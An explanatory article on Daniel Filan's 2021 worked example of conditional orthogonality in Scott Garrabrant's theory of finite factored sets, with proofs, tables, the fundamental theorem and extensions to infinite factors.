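# Daniel Filan's example of conditional orthogonality in finite factored sets

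## What is a finite factored set, and why did its definition need an example?

A finite factored set is a finite collection of possible worlds together with a list of basic questions about them, chosen so that every combination of answers fits exactly one world. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that does mathematical research on the safety of advanced AI), presented the idea in May 2021. He wanted to describe which features of a world depend on separate things, and which features come before others. The theory's central definition, conditional orthogonality, specifies when two features depend on separate underlying factors, given some fact about the world. In July 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, published a worked example of that definition on the web forum LessWrong. Following it requires the simpler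 definitions that apply before anything is known about the world, all of which can be illustrated with two bits.

### Partitions and factors on two bits

The base set S consists of the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, each treated as one possible world. A partition of S divides it into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. A partition can be read as a question, with worlds grouped by their answer. For example, the partition for "What is the first bit?" has 00 and 01 in one part and 10 and 11 in the other. The value of a partition at a world is the answer to its question in that world. Three partitions matter here.

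| World | First (what is the first bit?) | Second (what is the second bit?) | Equal (are the bits equal?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a factorization of a set S as a set B of partitions of S such that any choice of one part from each partition has exactly one point in common. The definition excludes partitions with a single part, since they don't distinguish between any points of S. The partitions in B are called factors, and a finite set S together with its factorization B is a finite factored set.

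First and Second form a factorization because each string lists exactly those two answers. First and Equal also form one, because the four combinations of their answers match the four worlds one to one. If the first bit is 0, the world is 00 when the bits are equal and 01 when they differ. If the first bit is 1, the world is 11 when the bits are equal and 10 when they differ.

The partition First fails the test by itself because two worlds have first bit 0. All three partitions together also fail, because no world has first bit 0, second bit 0 and unequal bits.

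Second and Equal also form a factorization, by the same check as First and Equal. The only other factorization of a four-point set has a single factor, the question "Which world is it?", which brings the total to four. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to the size of S, so a set with a prime number of points has only the single-factor factorization. Composite sizes allow more. Garrabrant counts 61 factorizations of a six-point set and 1,681 of an eight-point set. He was surprised to find the sequence of these counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and added it in April 2021.

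John Wentworth, an audience member at one of Garrabrant's talks, described a factored set as a set with a coordinate system attached, which is an easier picture for many readers. *Finite Factored Sets* (Bensinger and Garrabrant, 2021) includes his remark alongside the transcript. On two bits, First and Second form one coordinate system, and First and Equal form another.

### History, orthogonality and time

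The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the value of X. More exactly, it is the smallest H ⊆ B such that, for all s and t in S, if s and t have the same value on every factor in H, they have the same value on X.

"Smallest" here means contained in every other set of factors that determines X, and the existence of such a set needs proof. Suppose the factors in C determine X, and so do the factors in D. Take two worlds s and t that agree on every factor that C and D share. Let r be the world that matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others. This world exists because every combination of factor values picks out a point of S; Garrabrant calls a point built this way a chimera. Since r agrees with s on C, it has the same value of X as s. It also agrees with t on D, because it matches t outside C, and s and t agree on the shared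 factors. So r has the same value of X as t, and therefore s and t have the same value of X. This shows that the factors shared by C and D determine X, so the intersection of all the sets that determine X also determines X.

The argument intersects two sets of factors at a time, so it requires a finite number of factors. In Filan's AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant gives an example where it fails. In it, each factor is one bit of an infinite string, and the question is whether the string has finitely many ones. Any infinite tail of the string determines the answer, however late it starts. But no bit belongs to every tail, so the intersection of all the tails is empty, and an empty set of factors can't determine the answer.

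Partitions X and Y are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains a factor that is not in h(X).

With First and Second as the factors, h(First) is {First} and h(Second) is {Second}, so the two are orthogonal and neither is before the other. To know whether the bits are equal one needs both of them, which makes h(Equal) the whole set {First, Second}. Both bits are then strictly before Equal, and neither is orthogonal to it. With First and Equal as the factors, the results change:

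| | Factors: First and Second | Factors: First and Equal |
|---|---|---|
| h(First) | {First} | {First} |
| h(Second) | {Second} | {First, Equal} |
| h(Equal) | {First, Second} | {Equal} |
| Orthogonal pair | First and Second | First and Equal |
| Order in time | both bits strictly before Equal | First and Equal strictly before Second |

Both columns contain the same four worlds, but Second and Equal swap places in time. One column fits a story in which two people each toss a coin and a referee announces whether the coins match. The other fits a story in which one person tosses a coin and a second person decides, without looking, whether to copy or reverse the result, so the second bit is determined last. The two stories share a list of worlds but differ in their choice of factors, and "before" in this theory is always relative to that choice.

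Orthogonality also requires more than every combination of answers being possible. In the referee's story, every pairing of First with Equal occurs in some world, but the two are not orthogonal because turning over the first coin alone also changes the referee's announcement. Garrabrant similarly says in the interview that if two partitions are orthogonal, tweaking one should have no effect on the other.

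The difference doesn't always appear in the statistics. If both coins are fair, the first coin and the announcement are statistically independent. If the second coin instead has a 70% chance of landing 0, they are dependent, because the coins match 70% of the time when the first shows 0 but only 30% of the time when it shows 1. Garrabrant treats the independence in the fair-coin case as a numerical coincidence. He reserves "independence" for probabilities and "orthogonality" for the underlying structure.

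Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) gives a larger example that shows why he thought the word "time" was fair. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is deterministic, so the starting board fixes the whole run, and the factors can be the questions "Was this cell alive at the start?", one per cell. The history of a cell's state after one step is a square of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a square of twenty-five. An earlier state is before a later one if its square lies inside the later one's square, and two states are orthogonal if their squares do not overlap. Garrabrant compares these squares to past light cones in physics, the regions of spacetime from which anything could have influenced a given event.

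### Starting from worlds instead of variables

Garrabrant was building on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose theory of causal inference lets researchers learn about cause and effect from statistical data. Pearl draws the variables of a problem as points in a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. The arrows cannot form loops. One can then use a rule called d-separation to work out from the graph which variables must be independent of each other given the values of certain others.

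Garrabrant admires this work, but he objects that it starts with the variables already chosen. The usual description says that Pearl, "given a collection of variables" and a joint probability distribution over them, can often infer which variables come first. In Garrabrant's view, deciding how to divide the world into variables is a large part of the task. His paper gives the case of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons carefully from the wrong variables. He wanted to start with only a set of possible worlds and a probability distribution over them, and to use the data to help choose the variables too.

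The obvious approach, treating every partition of the set as a variable and applying Pearl's methods to them all, fails because so many partitions are functions of one another. For instance, First and Second together completely determine Equal, and the part of Pearl's theory that Garrabrant wanted to imitate works badly with variables that determine each other. Factored sets avoid this problem because any partition has a history, however it relates to the others.

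Factors differ from the points in Pearl's graph, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Y depends partly on X and partly on chance. Pearl would draw a point for X, a point for Y, and an arrow from X to Y. Garrabrant explained to Filan that in a factored set, one factor would hold whatever goes into X, and another would hold the extra randomness that goes into Y once X is fixed. Y would be a partition computed from both factors.

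Another reason came from Garrabrant's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent has a rough model of its own future actions, and he wanted to treat the rough and detailed versions as descriptions of the same thing at different levels of detail. Pearl's graphs make that awkward. If one variable is a copy of another, the graph still has to show which of the two affects a third variable, and Garrabrant thinks that question has no answer.

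In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, an account of the meeting where Garrabrant first gave the talk, Hirsh credits the theory with recovering much of Pearl's work on causal inference without taking the variables or the graph for granted. Garrabrant grants that Pearl can sometimes infer an order in time where factored sets cannot, and attributes this to Pearl's additional assumptions about how the world divides into variables. That explanation is reasonable, but a researcher with good grounds for those assumptions will not want to give them up.

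### From the talk to Filan's post

That meeting was an online summit of MIRI researchers and category theorists in May 2021. On 23 May, Garrabrant posted a transcript of the talk on LessWrong and gave a second version to the forum's members. The announcement, *This Sunday 12pm PT Scott Garrabrant on Finite Factored Sets*, described finite factored sets as a proposed successor to Pearl's style of causal reasoning.

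Filan was in the audience for the second version, and in the chat log that Bensinger and Garrabrant published, he tested the definitions on small cases. He asked for an example in which the history of X is not just X. A little later he guessed that, in the plane, the history of "is x positive?" is the x-coordinate alone, and that this question is orthogonal to "is y positive?" Others confirmed both guesses, and he concluded that orthogonal facts "come from different facts".

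Garrabrant also showed a slide with the definition of conditional orthogonality at the same event, but he told the audience that it was "pretty hard to motivate". He offered no intuitive case for the definition as a whole and asked them to judge it by its consequences. The main consequence is a theorem that conditional orthogonality is equivalent to conditional independence in every probability distribution that respects the factors.

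Over the next weeks Garrabrant published the theory in written instalments. His June post *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) covered history, orthogonality and time, but not conditional orthogonality. Filan caught a wrong symbol in one of its proofs. In his podcast interview with Garrabrant, released on 24 June, Filan described conditional orthogonality only as "a little bit more complicated but kind of similar" to the plain kind. A week later MIRI (2021) told its newsletter readers that finite factored sets were among its largest results to date.

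Filan posted his example on 6 July and a follow-up on 7 July, according to LessWrong's index of posts on *Finite Factored Sets*. He began the first post by explaining that he was writing it because he found the definition of conditional orthogonality very confusing, and other people had told him it went over their heads. He knew of no public example of anyone showing that they understood it. He had not really understood it himself until an hour before, although he had already heard the talk, corrected the notation and interviewed the inventor for a podcast.

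Garrabrant published his written treatment of the conditional case on 9 July, three days after Filan's first post, and the full paper followed in September. Worked examples were still scarce in March 2022, when Thomas Kehrenberg gave the shortage of secondary literature as the reason for writing up some of his own in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*.

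## How does the example work, step by step?

Filan's base set S consists of the points (x1, x2, x3, x4) in four-dimensional space whose coordinates are all between −2 and 2. Most people can't picture four dimensions, but he thought that three would have made a much worse example. The factor X1 groups points by their value of x1, and X2, X3 and X4 do the same for the other coordinates. Any choice of four values picks out exactly one point, so B = {X1, X2, X3, X4} is a factorization of S.

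A finite factored set has to be finite, but there are infinitely many numbers between −2 and 2. In a footnote, Filan suggests using only numbers with two decimal places. Each coordinate then has 401 possible values, and S has 401⁴ points, or about 26 billion. He adds that this doesn't really change anything, which is right because the calculation below works the same way for both versions.

The example asks what happens once one knows that a point lies in E, the set of points with x1 + x2 + x3 = 1. Filan later edited the post to add a picture. The first three coordinates give a position in a room, measured from the north-east corner of the floor, and x4 is the time. A flat sheet of metal leans over that corner, resting on the floor and against both walls. E then consists of the places on the sheet, at every moment. (Coordinates in S can be negative, so strictly E continues through the walls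 and the floor, but this makes no difference to the answer.)

Without any conditioning, each factor's history is just that factor, so all four are orthogonal to one another. Now suppose that a fly is on the sheet (event E). Its height depends on its distance from each wall, so the three space coordinates constrain one another. The sheet does not move, so knowing that the fly is on it tells us nothing about the time. X1 should therefore stay orthogonal to X4 given E, but not to X2.

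### The two conditions

The conditional history of a partition X given E, written h(X|E), is the smallest set of factors H ⊆ B that meets two conditions:

1. For all s and t in E, if s and t have the same value on every factor in H, then they have the same value on X.
2. For all s and t in E and every r in S, if r matches s on every factor in H and matches t on every factor outside H, then r is in E.

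Two partitions X and Y are conditionally orthogonal given E if h(X|E) and h(Y|E) share no factor.

The first condition applies the definition of plain history only to points in E. For any point in E, the values of the factors in H must be enough to determine the value of X.

The second condition involves only H and E. The point r is a chimera of s and t, and the condition holds if every chimera of two points in E is also in E. When E is all of S, the condition always holds because every chimera is in S, so h(X|S) equals h(X).

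In his talk, Garrabrant described the second condition as a way to split up the check of whether a point is in E. One inspector sees the point's values on the factors in H, and a second sees its values on all the other factors. Each reports whether the values they see are consistent with the point being in E. The condition holds if the point is in E whenever both say yes.

In *Factored space models*, a later restatement of the theory, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) write the condition as a product, E = E_H × E_(B∖H). Here E_H is the set of all combinations of values on H that occur somewhere in E, and E_(B∖H) is the corresponding set for the remaining factors. The condition holds if pairing each member of one set with each member of the other gives exactly the points of E.

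### Testing {X1}

Filan uses three points to show that {X1}, the obvious first guess for h(X1|E), fails the second condition, although it determines the value of X1.

| Point | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x1 + x2 + x3 | In E? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| t | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | yes |
| r (x1 from s, the rest from t) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | no |

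Suppose the two inspectors examine r, which is not in E. One sees only x1 = 0.5 and answers yes, because s is in E and has that value. The other sees the remaining three values and also answers yes, because t is in E and has those values.

{X1} fails the second condition by a wide margin. In the two-decimal version, all 401 values of x1 occur in E, as do 110,601 different pairs of values for x2 and x3, but each pair occurs with only one value of x1. For {X1} to meet the condition, each pair would have to occur with all 401 values, which would make E 401 times as large.

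### Checking all sixteen sets

Filan states that h(X1|E) and h(X2|E) are both {X1, X2, X3} and leaves the check to the reader. Four factors have only sixteen subsets, so the reader can check them all. The second condition is the easiest place to start because it does not depend on X, so the results apply to every partition.

Take any s and t in E, and let r match s on H and t everywhere else. Whether r is in E depends only on its first three coordinates, so it makes no difference whether H contains X4, which leaves four cases.

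| Which of X1, X2 and X3 are in H? | Number of such sets H | Sum of r's first three coordinates | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | holds |
| Only Xi | 6 | 1 + (si − ti) | fails |
| All but Xk | 6 | 1 + (tk − sk) | fails |
| All three | 2 | 1 | holds |

In the top and bottom rows, the first three coordinates of r come from a single point of E, so they sum to 1. In the middle rows, one of the three comes from a different point than the other two, so the sum differs from 1 by the difference between s and t on that coordinate. In Filan's test of {X1}, for example, s1 − t1 = 0.3 and the sum is 1.3. Each of the three coordinates varies within E, so in every middle row some pair s and t gives a sum other than 1.

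So only four of the sixteen sets meet the second condition: the empty set, {X4}, {X1, X2, X3} and the full set B. The next step is to check which of these determine the value of each factor within E.

| Set H | Determines X1 within E? | Determines X4 within E? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | no | no |
| {X4} | no | yes |
| {X1, X2, X3} | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes |

The empty set determines a partition only if that partition has the same value throughout E, and X1 and X4 each take more than one value in E. {X4} does not determine X1, because the fly could be at different places on the sheet at a given moment. {X1, X2, X3} does not determine X4, because the fly could be at a given place at different moments.

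The smallest set with a "yes" for X1 is {X1, X2, X3}, so that is h(X1|E). The same reasoning gives h(X2|E) = h(X3|E) = {X1, X2, X3}. The smallest set with a "yes" for X4 is {X4}, so h(X4|E) = {X4}. X1 and X4 are orthogonal given E because their conditional histories share no factor. X1 and X2 are not orthogonal given E because their conditional histories are identical.

Filan works through the second condition for {X4} using the point r again. One inspector sees only x4 = 0.7, and the other sees 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 together. The second inspector can add these up, get 1.3 and answer no, so r no longer passes the split check.

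He concludes that if E entangles some factors, a conditional history must contain either all of them or none. A minimal group of factors entangled in this way can be called a block. E has two blocks, {X1, X2, X3} and {X4}. Each can be included or left out, which gives the four sets that meet the second condition.

Blocks make other conditional histories quick to find. The conditional history of "Is x1 greater than x2?" is {X1, X2, X3}, even though the question doesn't mention x3. "Is x1 greater than x4?" involves both blocks, so its conditional history is B. Garrabrant proves that the conditional history of two partitions taken together is the union of their separate conditional histories. In Filan's room, the time is therefore orthogonal to the fly's whole position on the sheet, as well as to each coordinate separately.

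### A slip in the argument for X1

Filan's answers are all correct, but one of his reasons is wrong. He argues that h(X1|E) must contain X1 by the first condition, because nobody can know x1 without learning it directly, even if they know that the point is in E. But someone who knows that the point is in E and that x2 and x3 are both 0.4 can subtract these from 1 to find that x1 is 0.2.

So {X2, X3} meets the first condition for X1, just as {X1} does. Ten of the sixteen sets meet it: the eight that contain X1, and {X2, X3} and {X2, X3, X4}. A smallest such set would have to be contained in both {X1} and {X2, X3}, so it would be empty. But the empty set does not determine X1, so h(X1|E) would not exist with the first condition alone.

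Choosing the set with the fewest factors would not solve this problem. It would give {X1} for X1 and {X2} for X2, making the two orthogonal given E, which is wrong. In other cases, it would give no answer. In his talk, Garrabrant described two people who each have a bit and know that their bits are equal. Either bit determines the first person's bit, so there are two disjoint sets of one factor each and no reason to prefer either.

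Filan makes the same argument for X4, and in this case it works. Within E, x4 can take any value whatever the other three coordinates are, so the first condition alone requires X4 to be in its own conditional history.

The argument for X1 can be fixed by using both conditions. Together they imply that a factor b belongs to h(b|E) whenever b takes at least two values within E. Suppose that some set H meets both conditions for b but does not contain b. Choose s and t in E with different values of b, and let r match s on H and t on all the other factors. By the second condition, r is in E. Since r and s are both in E and agree on H, by the first condition they have the same value of b. But r also has the same value of b as t, because b is outside H. This contradicts the choice of s and t.

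If H is {X2, X3} and s and t are the same as in Filan's test, r is (0.2, 0.25, 0.25, 0.7). Its first three coordinates sum to 0.7, so r is outside E and {X2, X3} fails the second condition. The conclusion that X1 belongs to h(X1|E) therefore still holds.

### Why a smallest set always exists

Garrabrant proves that for any X and any E, there is a smallest set that meets both conditions, which the example alone does not show. He first combines the conditions into one requirement on a set H: for all s and t in E, the chimera that matches s on H and t elsewhere must be in E and have the same value of X as s.

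This combined requirement is equivalent to the original two conditions. If both conditions hold, the chimera is in E by the second. It then has the same value of X as s by the first, because the chimera and s agree on H. Conversely, the combined requirement includes the second condition. It also implies the first, because if s and t agree on H, the chimera is t, so t has the same value of X as s.

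Now suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, both meet the requirement, and take any s and t in E. The proof builds a chimera in two steps:

1. Let u match s on D and t elsewhere. Because D meets the requirement, u is in E and has the same value of X as s.
2. Let v match u on C and t elsewhere. Because C meets the requirement and u is in E, v is also in E and has the same value of X as u, and therefore the same value as s.

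The point v has the values of s on the factors that C and D share, and the values of t on all the others. So C ∩ D meets the requirement too. The full set B always meets it, so the intersection of all qualifying sets is the smallest one, as with plain history.

The second step works only because u is in E. With C = {X1} and D = {X2, X3}, and the same s and t as before, u is (0.2, 0.25, 0.25, 0.7), the point outside E from the repair above. The first condition applies only to points in E, so it doesn't apply to u, and the proof fails. In a remark after his Proposition 20, Garrabrant notes that, in general, the second condition is necessary for intersections of qualifying sets to qualify.

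Adding factors to a qualifying set can also disqualify it within E. This can't happen for plain history, where a set that determines X still determines it after factors are added. For example, {X4} meets both conditions for X4 within E, but {X1, X4} does not, because it splits the block {X1, X2, X3}. However, Garrabrant's proof shows that the union of two qualifying sets always qualifies.

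## Why does the definition need its second condition?

The second condition prevents X1 and X2 from being orthogonal given E, even though it does not mention X. E ties the factors together into blocks, and these blocks are the same whatever X is. X only affects the next step, where it selects some of the blocks.

### How E forms blocks and X selects them

If H meets the second condition, so does the set of factors outside H, because swapping s and t turns a chimera for one set into a chimera for the other. Intersections of sets that meet the condition also meet it. Garrabrant uses these facts to prove that the smallest non-empty sets that meet the condition never overlap and together cover all the factors. These smallest sets are the blocks, and a set meets the second condition exactly when it is a union of blocks.

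A block belongs to h(X|E) exactly when two points of E differ only on that block and have different values of X. In Filan's room, moving the fly along the sheet can change x1, but the passing of time alone cannot, so h(X1|E) is {X1, X2, X3}. In effect, E is a factored set whose factors are the blocks, and the conditional history is the ordinary history within it.

Garrabrant and colleagues show why the second condition is needed with two coins that are known to match, much like Garrabrant's two people with equal bits. Without the condition, {first coin} and {second coin} could serve as the two histories, and the coins would count as orthogonal. But if the coins are fair, the probability that both land 1 given a match is 1/2, and independence would require 1/4. The second condition puts both coins in a single block, because 01 is a chimera of 00 and 11 in which the coins don't match.

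*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) explains the second condition as an independence requirement. Suppose the factors are independent before E is known and every point of S has positive probability. Then H meets the second condition exactly when, given E, the combined values of the factors in H are independent of the combined values of all the other factors.

If E contains every chimera, learning E amounts to learning something about the factors in H and, separately, something about the rest, so the two groups remain independent given E. Conversely, suppose the two groups are independent given E. Any values of the factors in H that occur in E have positive probability given E, and so do any values of the remaining factors that occur in E. By independence, their combination also has positive probability given E, so it must be in E.

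### The same event with bits

The probabilities are easiest to see if each coordinate can only be 0 or 1. S then has 16 points, and Filan's equation x1 + x2 + x3 = 1 means exactly one of the first three bits is 1. Six points satisfy it, because the 1 can be in any of three positions and x4 can take either value. The blocks are the same as before.

If all four bits are fair, each of the six points has probability 1/6 given E. So x1 and x2 are each 1 with probability 1/3, and x4 is 1 with probability 1/2.

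| Event | Probability given E | Probability if the two bits were independent given E |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 0 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 |
| x1 = 1 and x4 = 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |

Garrabrant connects blocks to probabilities through what he calls the characteristic polynomial of E. Write p1 for the answer "x1 is 1" and q1 for the answer "x1 is 0", and similarly for the other bits. Each point becomes a product of four symbols; for example, the point (1, 0, 0, 1) becomes p1q2q3p4. The characteristic polynomial Q_E is the sum of these products over all the points of E. Here it splits into two parts:

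Q_E = (p1q2q3 + q1p2q3 + q1q2p3)(p4 + q4)

If the bits are independent and the symbols stand for their probabilities, Q_E is the probability of E. For fair bits, this is 3/8 × 1 = 3/8, which matches the fact that E contains six of the 16 points.

The part for the first three bits does not split any further. No symbol appears twice in a term, so two polynomials that multiply to give this part can't share any symbols, and no terms can merge when they are multiplied out. This part has three terms, so the numbers of terms in the two polynomials must multiply to three. Since three is prime, one of the polynomials would have to be a single term. At least one of the first three bits would then have the same value throughout E, and none of them does.

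Garrabrant proves that this correspondence holds in general. Each block contributes one polynomial that can't be split further, and Q_E is the product of these polynomials. This is because p1 and q1 can never appear in the same term, so each factor's symbols must all go into the same part when Q_E is split. Any split of Q_E therefore divides the factors into two groups, both of which meet the second condition.

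### The fundamental theorem

A product distribution is a probability distribution in which the factors are independent. The probability of each point is then the product of the probabilities of its factor values. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given E if and only if they are independent given E in every product distribution. Independence given E means that, for every value x of X and every value y of Y,

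P(x and E) × P(y and E) = P(x and y and E) × P(E)

This form avoids dividing by P(E), which may be zero.

A short calculation proves that orthogonality implies independence. Suppose that X and Y are orthogonal given E, and let H be h(X|E). By the second condition, Q_E is a product A × B, where A contains the symbols for the factors in H and B contains the rest. Requiring X to have the value x replaces A with a smaller polynomial A_x and leaves B unchanged. Requiring Y to have the value y replaces B with some B_y and leaves A unchanged, because Y depends only on factors outside H. Both sides of the equation then equal A × B × A_x × B_y.

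The converse is harder. Suppose that X and Y are independent given E in every product distribution. The proof has four steps:

1. Replace each probability in the equation with its characteristic polynomial. The two sides agree whenever the symbols stand for the probabilities of a product distribution. They also agree for any other positive numbers, because these can be rescaled to give such probabilities.
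2. Two polynomials that agree for all positive numbers are the same polynomial. Q_E therefore divides the product of the polynomials for "x and E" and "y and E", whichever x and y one chooses.
3. Now suppose that h(X|E) and h(Y|E) share a factor, and take the polynomial of the block that contains it. This polynomial can't be split, so whenever it divides a product, it divides one of the two things multiplied. It must therefore divide the polynomial for "x and E" for every x, or the polynomial for "y and E" for every y. Otherwise one could choose an x and a y for which it divided neither.
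4. If it divides the polynomial for every x, then changing the values in that block, while staying in E, never changes X. The block would then not belong to h(X|E), which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to Y.

In the example with the bits, the third step fails for x1 and x2. The polynomial for "x1 is 1 and E" is p1q2q3(p4 + q4), and the one for "x2 is 1 and E" is q1p2q3(p4 + q4). The three-term polynomial of the block {X1, X2, X3} divides neither, so x1 and x2 are dependent given E in at least one product distribution.

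Garrabrant and colleagues give a different proof, which Mayer developed. They call a factor relevant to an event A given E if changing the probabilities of that factor alone can change the probability of A given E. They prove that the conditional history of A contains exactly the relevant factors. This explains why X3 belongs to the history of "x1 is 1" given E, although x1 and x3 are different bits. If the third bit is 1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, the probability that x1 is 1 given E falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Changing the probabilities of the fourth bit has no effect.

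To prove the theorem, they take two product distributions P and Q that differ only in one factor. Their average is also a product distribution. If A and D are events that are independent given E in all three distributions, a few lines of algebra yield

(P(A|E) − Q(A|E)) × (Q(D|E) − P(D|E)) = 0

So moving from P to Q can change the probability of A or of D, but not both. The proof then extends this from single pairs of distributions to all such pairs, which shows that no factor is relevant to both events. The longest part of the proof is showing that the relevant factors form the conditional history.

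### Why independence must hold in every distribution

Two partitions can be independent under one product distribution by coincidence, so a single distribution is not enough to establish orthogonality. Let E′ be the event that x1 + x2 + x3 is odd. The first three bits must then be 100, 010, 001 or 111, and X1, X2 and X3 again form one block, so the first two bits are not orthogonal given E′. If the bits are fair, these four cases are equally likely. Given E′, x1 and x2 are each 1 with probability 1/2, and both are 1 with probability 1/4, so they are independent.

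Now let each bit be 1 with probability 3/4. The case 111 has weight 27/64 and each of the others has weight 3/64, for a total of 36/64. Given E′, both bits are 1 with probability 27/36. Each separately is 1 with probability 30/36, or 5/6, so if they were independent given E′, both would be 1 with probability 25/36.

The coincidence arises because the third bit is fair. Two bits are independent when the probability of 11 times that of 00 equals the probability of 10 times that of 01. Within E′, the difference between these two products is p1q1p2q2(p3² − q3²). Unless x1 or x2 is certain in advance, this is zero exactly when the third bit is fair, whatever the biases of the first two.

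Garrabrant and colleagues give another example of such a coincidence, involving two fair coins and whether they match. They write that it disappears if the first coin lands 0 with probability 51%, but the second coin has to be biased instead, as in the referee's story.

They also prove a stronger version of the theorem that doesn't require checking every product distribution. If X and Y are independent given E in some product distribution and in all those sufficiently close to it, then X and Y are orthogonal given E. So when independence is only a coincidence, as with the fair bits, arbitrarily small changes to the probabilities can destroy it.

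### Filan's worry about unbounded coordinates

Filan chose coordinates between −2 and 2 because he thought the example needed bounded ranges to work nicely. If x1 is 2, x2 can't be more than 1, because x3 would have to be below −2 for the three to sum to 1. If the coordinates could be any real numbers, every value of x2 would be possible whatever x1 was, because x3 could always bring the sum to 1. But X1 and X2 would still not be orthogonal given E, which he found weird.

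The odd-sum event E′ has the same feature, although each coordinate has only two values. Whatever x1 is, x2 can still be 0 or 1, because x3 can take the value that makes the sum odd. So the effect comes from x3 being able to offset the other two coordinates, which can happen with or without a bound.

In a comment under the post, Garrabrant replied that orthogonality requires more than every pair of values being possible. With unbounded coordinates, any value of x1 can occur with any value of x1 + x2, but nobody would want to call those two orthogonal. He described a coordinate system as a collection of "surgeries", each changing one coordinate and leaving the others alone. Within E, one can still change x4 by itself, or change x1, x2 and x3 together if the new values sum to 1, but changing x1 alone gives a point outside E.

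One could invent a surgery that raises x1 and lowers x2 by the same amount. Garrabrant objected that this surgery does not come from the original coordinate system. It is also arbitrary, because lowering x3 instead would keep the point in E too.

A probability calculation supports his answer. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent normal variables with the same variance, and we learn their sum. Given the sum, let V be the variance of each variable and C the covariance of each pair. The sum is now fixed, so its variance, 3V + 6C, is 0, and C = −V/2. The correlation between x1 and x2 is therefore −1/2. A high x1 doesn't rule out any value of x2, but it makes low values more likely.

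### Factors with infinitely many values

Filan noticed that his example didn't seem to need a finite base set. Garrabrant replied that he expected all his results so far to hold whenever the number of factors is finite, even if some factors have infinitely many values. In his paper, Garrabrant conjectures this for the fundamental theorem. With finitely many factors, conditional histories still exist, but the proof fails because a characteristic polynomial could have infinitely many terms.

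According to *Countably Factored Spaces*, a follow-up to Garrabrant's posts, Filan made early progress on the question by extending all the results, including the fundamental theorem, to countable base sets with finitely many factors. The tricky part was proving that independence implies orthogonality, and a forum member called TurnTrout contributed essential parts of that proof. The follow-up covers compact metric spaces, which include Filan's original cube of real numbers but not its unbounded version. It allows countably many factors, but proves only that orthogonality implies independence.

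The conjecture follows from the finite theorem if it covers every product distribution, including those that give positive probability to only finitely many points. A grid is the set of points that use only a chosen finite set of values for each factor. It is a finite factored set, and it contains every chimera of two of its points. So a set of factors that meets both conditions on a large grid also meets them on any smaller grid inside it, and enlarging a grid can only add factors to a conditional history.

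Since there are finitely many factors, the history stops growing at some grid. The set it has reached meets both conditions for any two points of E, because some larger grid contains both points. This set is therefore h(X|E). So if h(X|E) and h(Y|E) share a factor, they share it on some finite grid. By the finite theorem, X and Y are dependent given E in some product distribution on that grid. This is also a product distribution on S, with probability zero outside the grid. The other direction doesn't require a grid, because the calculation with A and B also works with the probabilities of measurable sets.

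The bit version is a grid of this kind, since it keeps only the values 0 and 1 of each coordinate. It lies inside Filan's space whether or not the coordinates are bounded. On this grid, x1 = 1 rules out x2 = 1, so the bits are enough to show that X1 and X2 are dependent given E in some product distribution on the unbounded space.

This argument has little bearing on continuous distributions such as the normal one. Under such a distribution, the event x1 + x2 + x3 = 1 has probability zero, so the independence equation holds trivially, with zero on both sides. The LessWrong post *the fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* presents a version of the theorem for finitely many factors that ignores sets of probability zero. Mayer allows any number of factors. He fixes a reference distribution and considers only product distributions that give probability zero to every event with reference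 probability zero. If the reference is normal, this excludes every distribution on a finite grid, so the grid argument can't replace his proof. He also conditions on a variable, such as the sum, instead of a single event, and lets the history vary with the outcome.

The reference distribution also removes an obstacle that Garrabrant found with infinitely many factors. If each factor is one bit of an infinite string, the questions "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are all the bits 1?" both depend on every bit, so they should not be orthogonal. But in every product distribution, a yes to at least one of them has probability zero, which makes the questions independent. In Mayer's theory, a yes to at least one of them has reference probability zero, so that question has an empty history and the two count as orthogonal. The April 2025 version of Mayer's paper leaves a version of the theory without a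 reference distribution to future work.

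## Can conditioning make related things orthogonal, and how does that help to infer time?

In Filan's first example, learning that a point lies in E either destroys orthogonality, as between X1 and X2, or preserves it, as between X1 and X4, but never creates it. Filan was dissatisfied because his title had seemed to promise interesting cases of conditional orthogonality. The next day he posted an example in which conditioning makes two related things orthogonal.

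### Two measurements of one height

Bob and Charlie each measure Alice's height, using instruments with separate sources of error. Their readings are related because both are close to her real height. But once someone knows her height, Bob's reading doesn't help them predict Charlie's.

Each element of Filan's base set is a triple of Alice's height, Bob's error and Charlie's error, and these three quantities are the factors. Bob's reading is the height plus Bob's error. Neither determines the reading alone, so the reading's history is {Height, Bob's error}. Likewise, the history of Charlie's reading is {Height, Charlie's error}. Both histories contain Height, so the readings are not orthogonal.

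Now let E be the set of triples in which Alice is 2 metres tall. A chimera of two points in E takes its height from one of them, and both heights are 2 metres, so every chimera is in E. Every set of factors therefore meets the second condition, and each factor is a block by itself. Within E, Bob's error alone determines his reading, so the conditional history of his reading is {Bob's error}. Likewise, the conditional history of Charlie's reading is {Charlie's error}. The two histories share no factor, so the readings are orthogonal given E.

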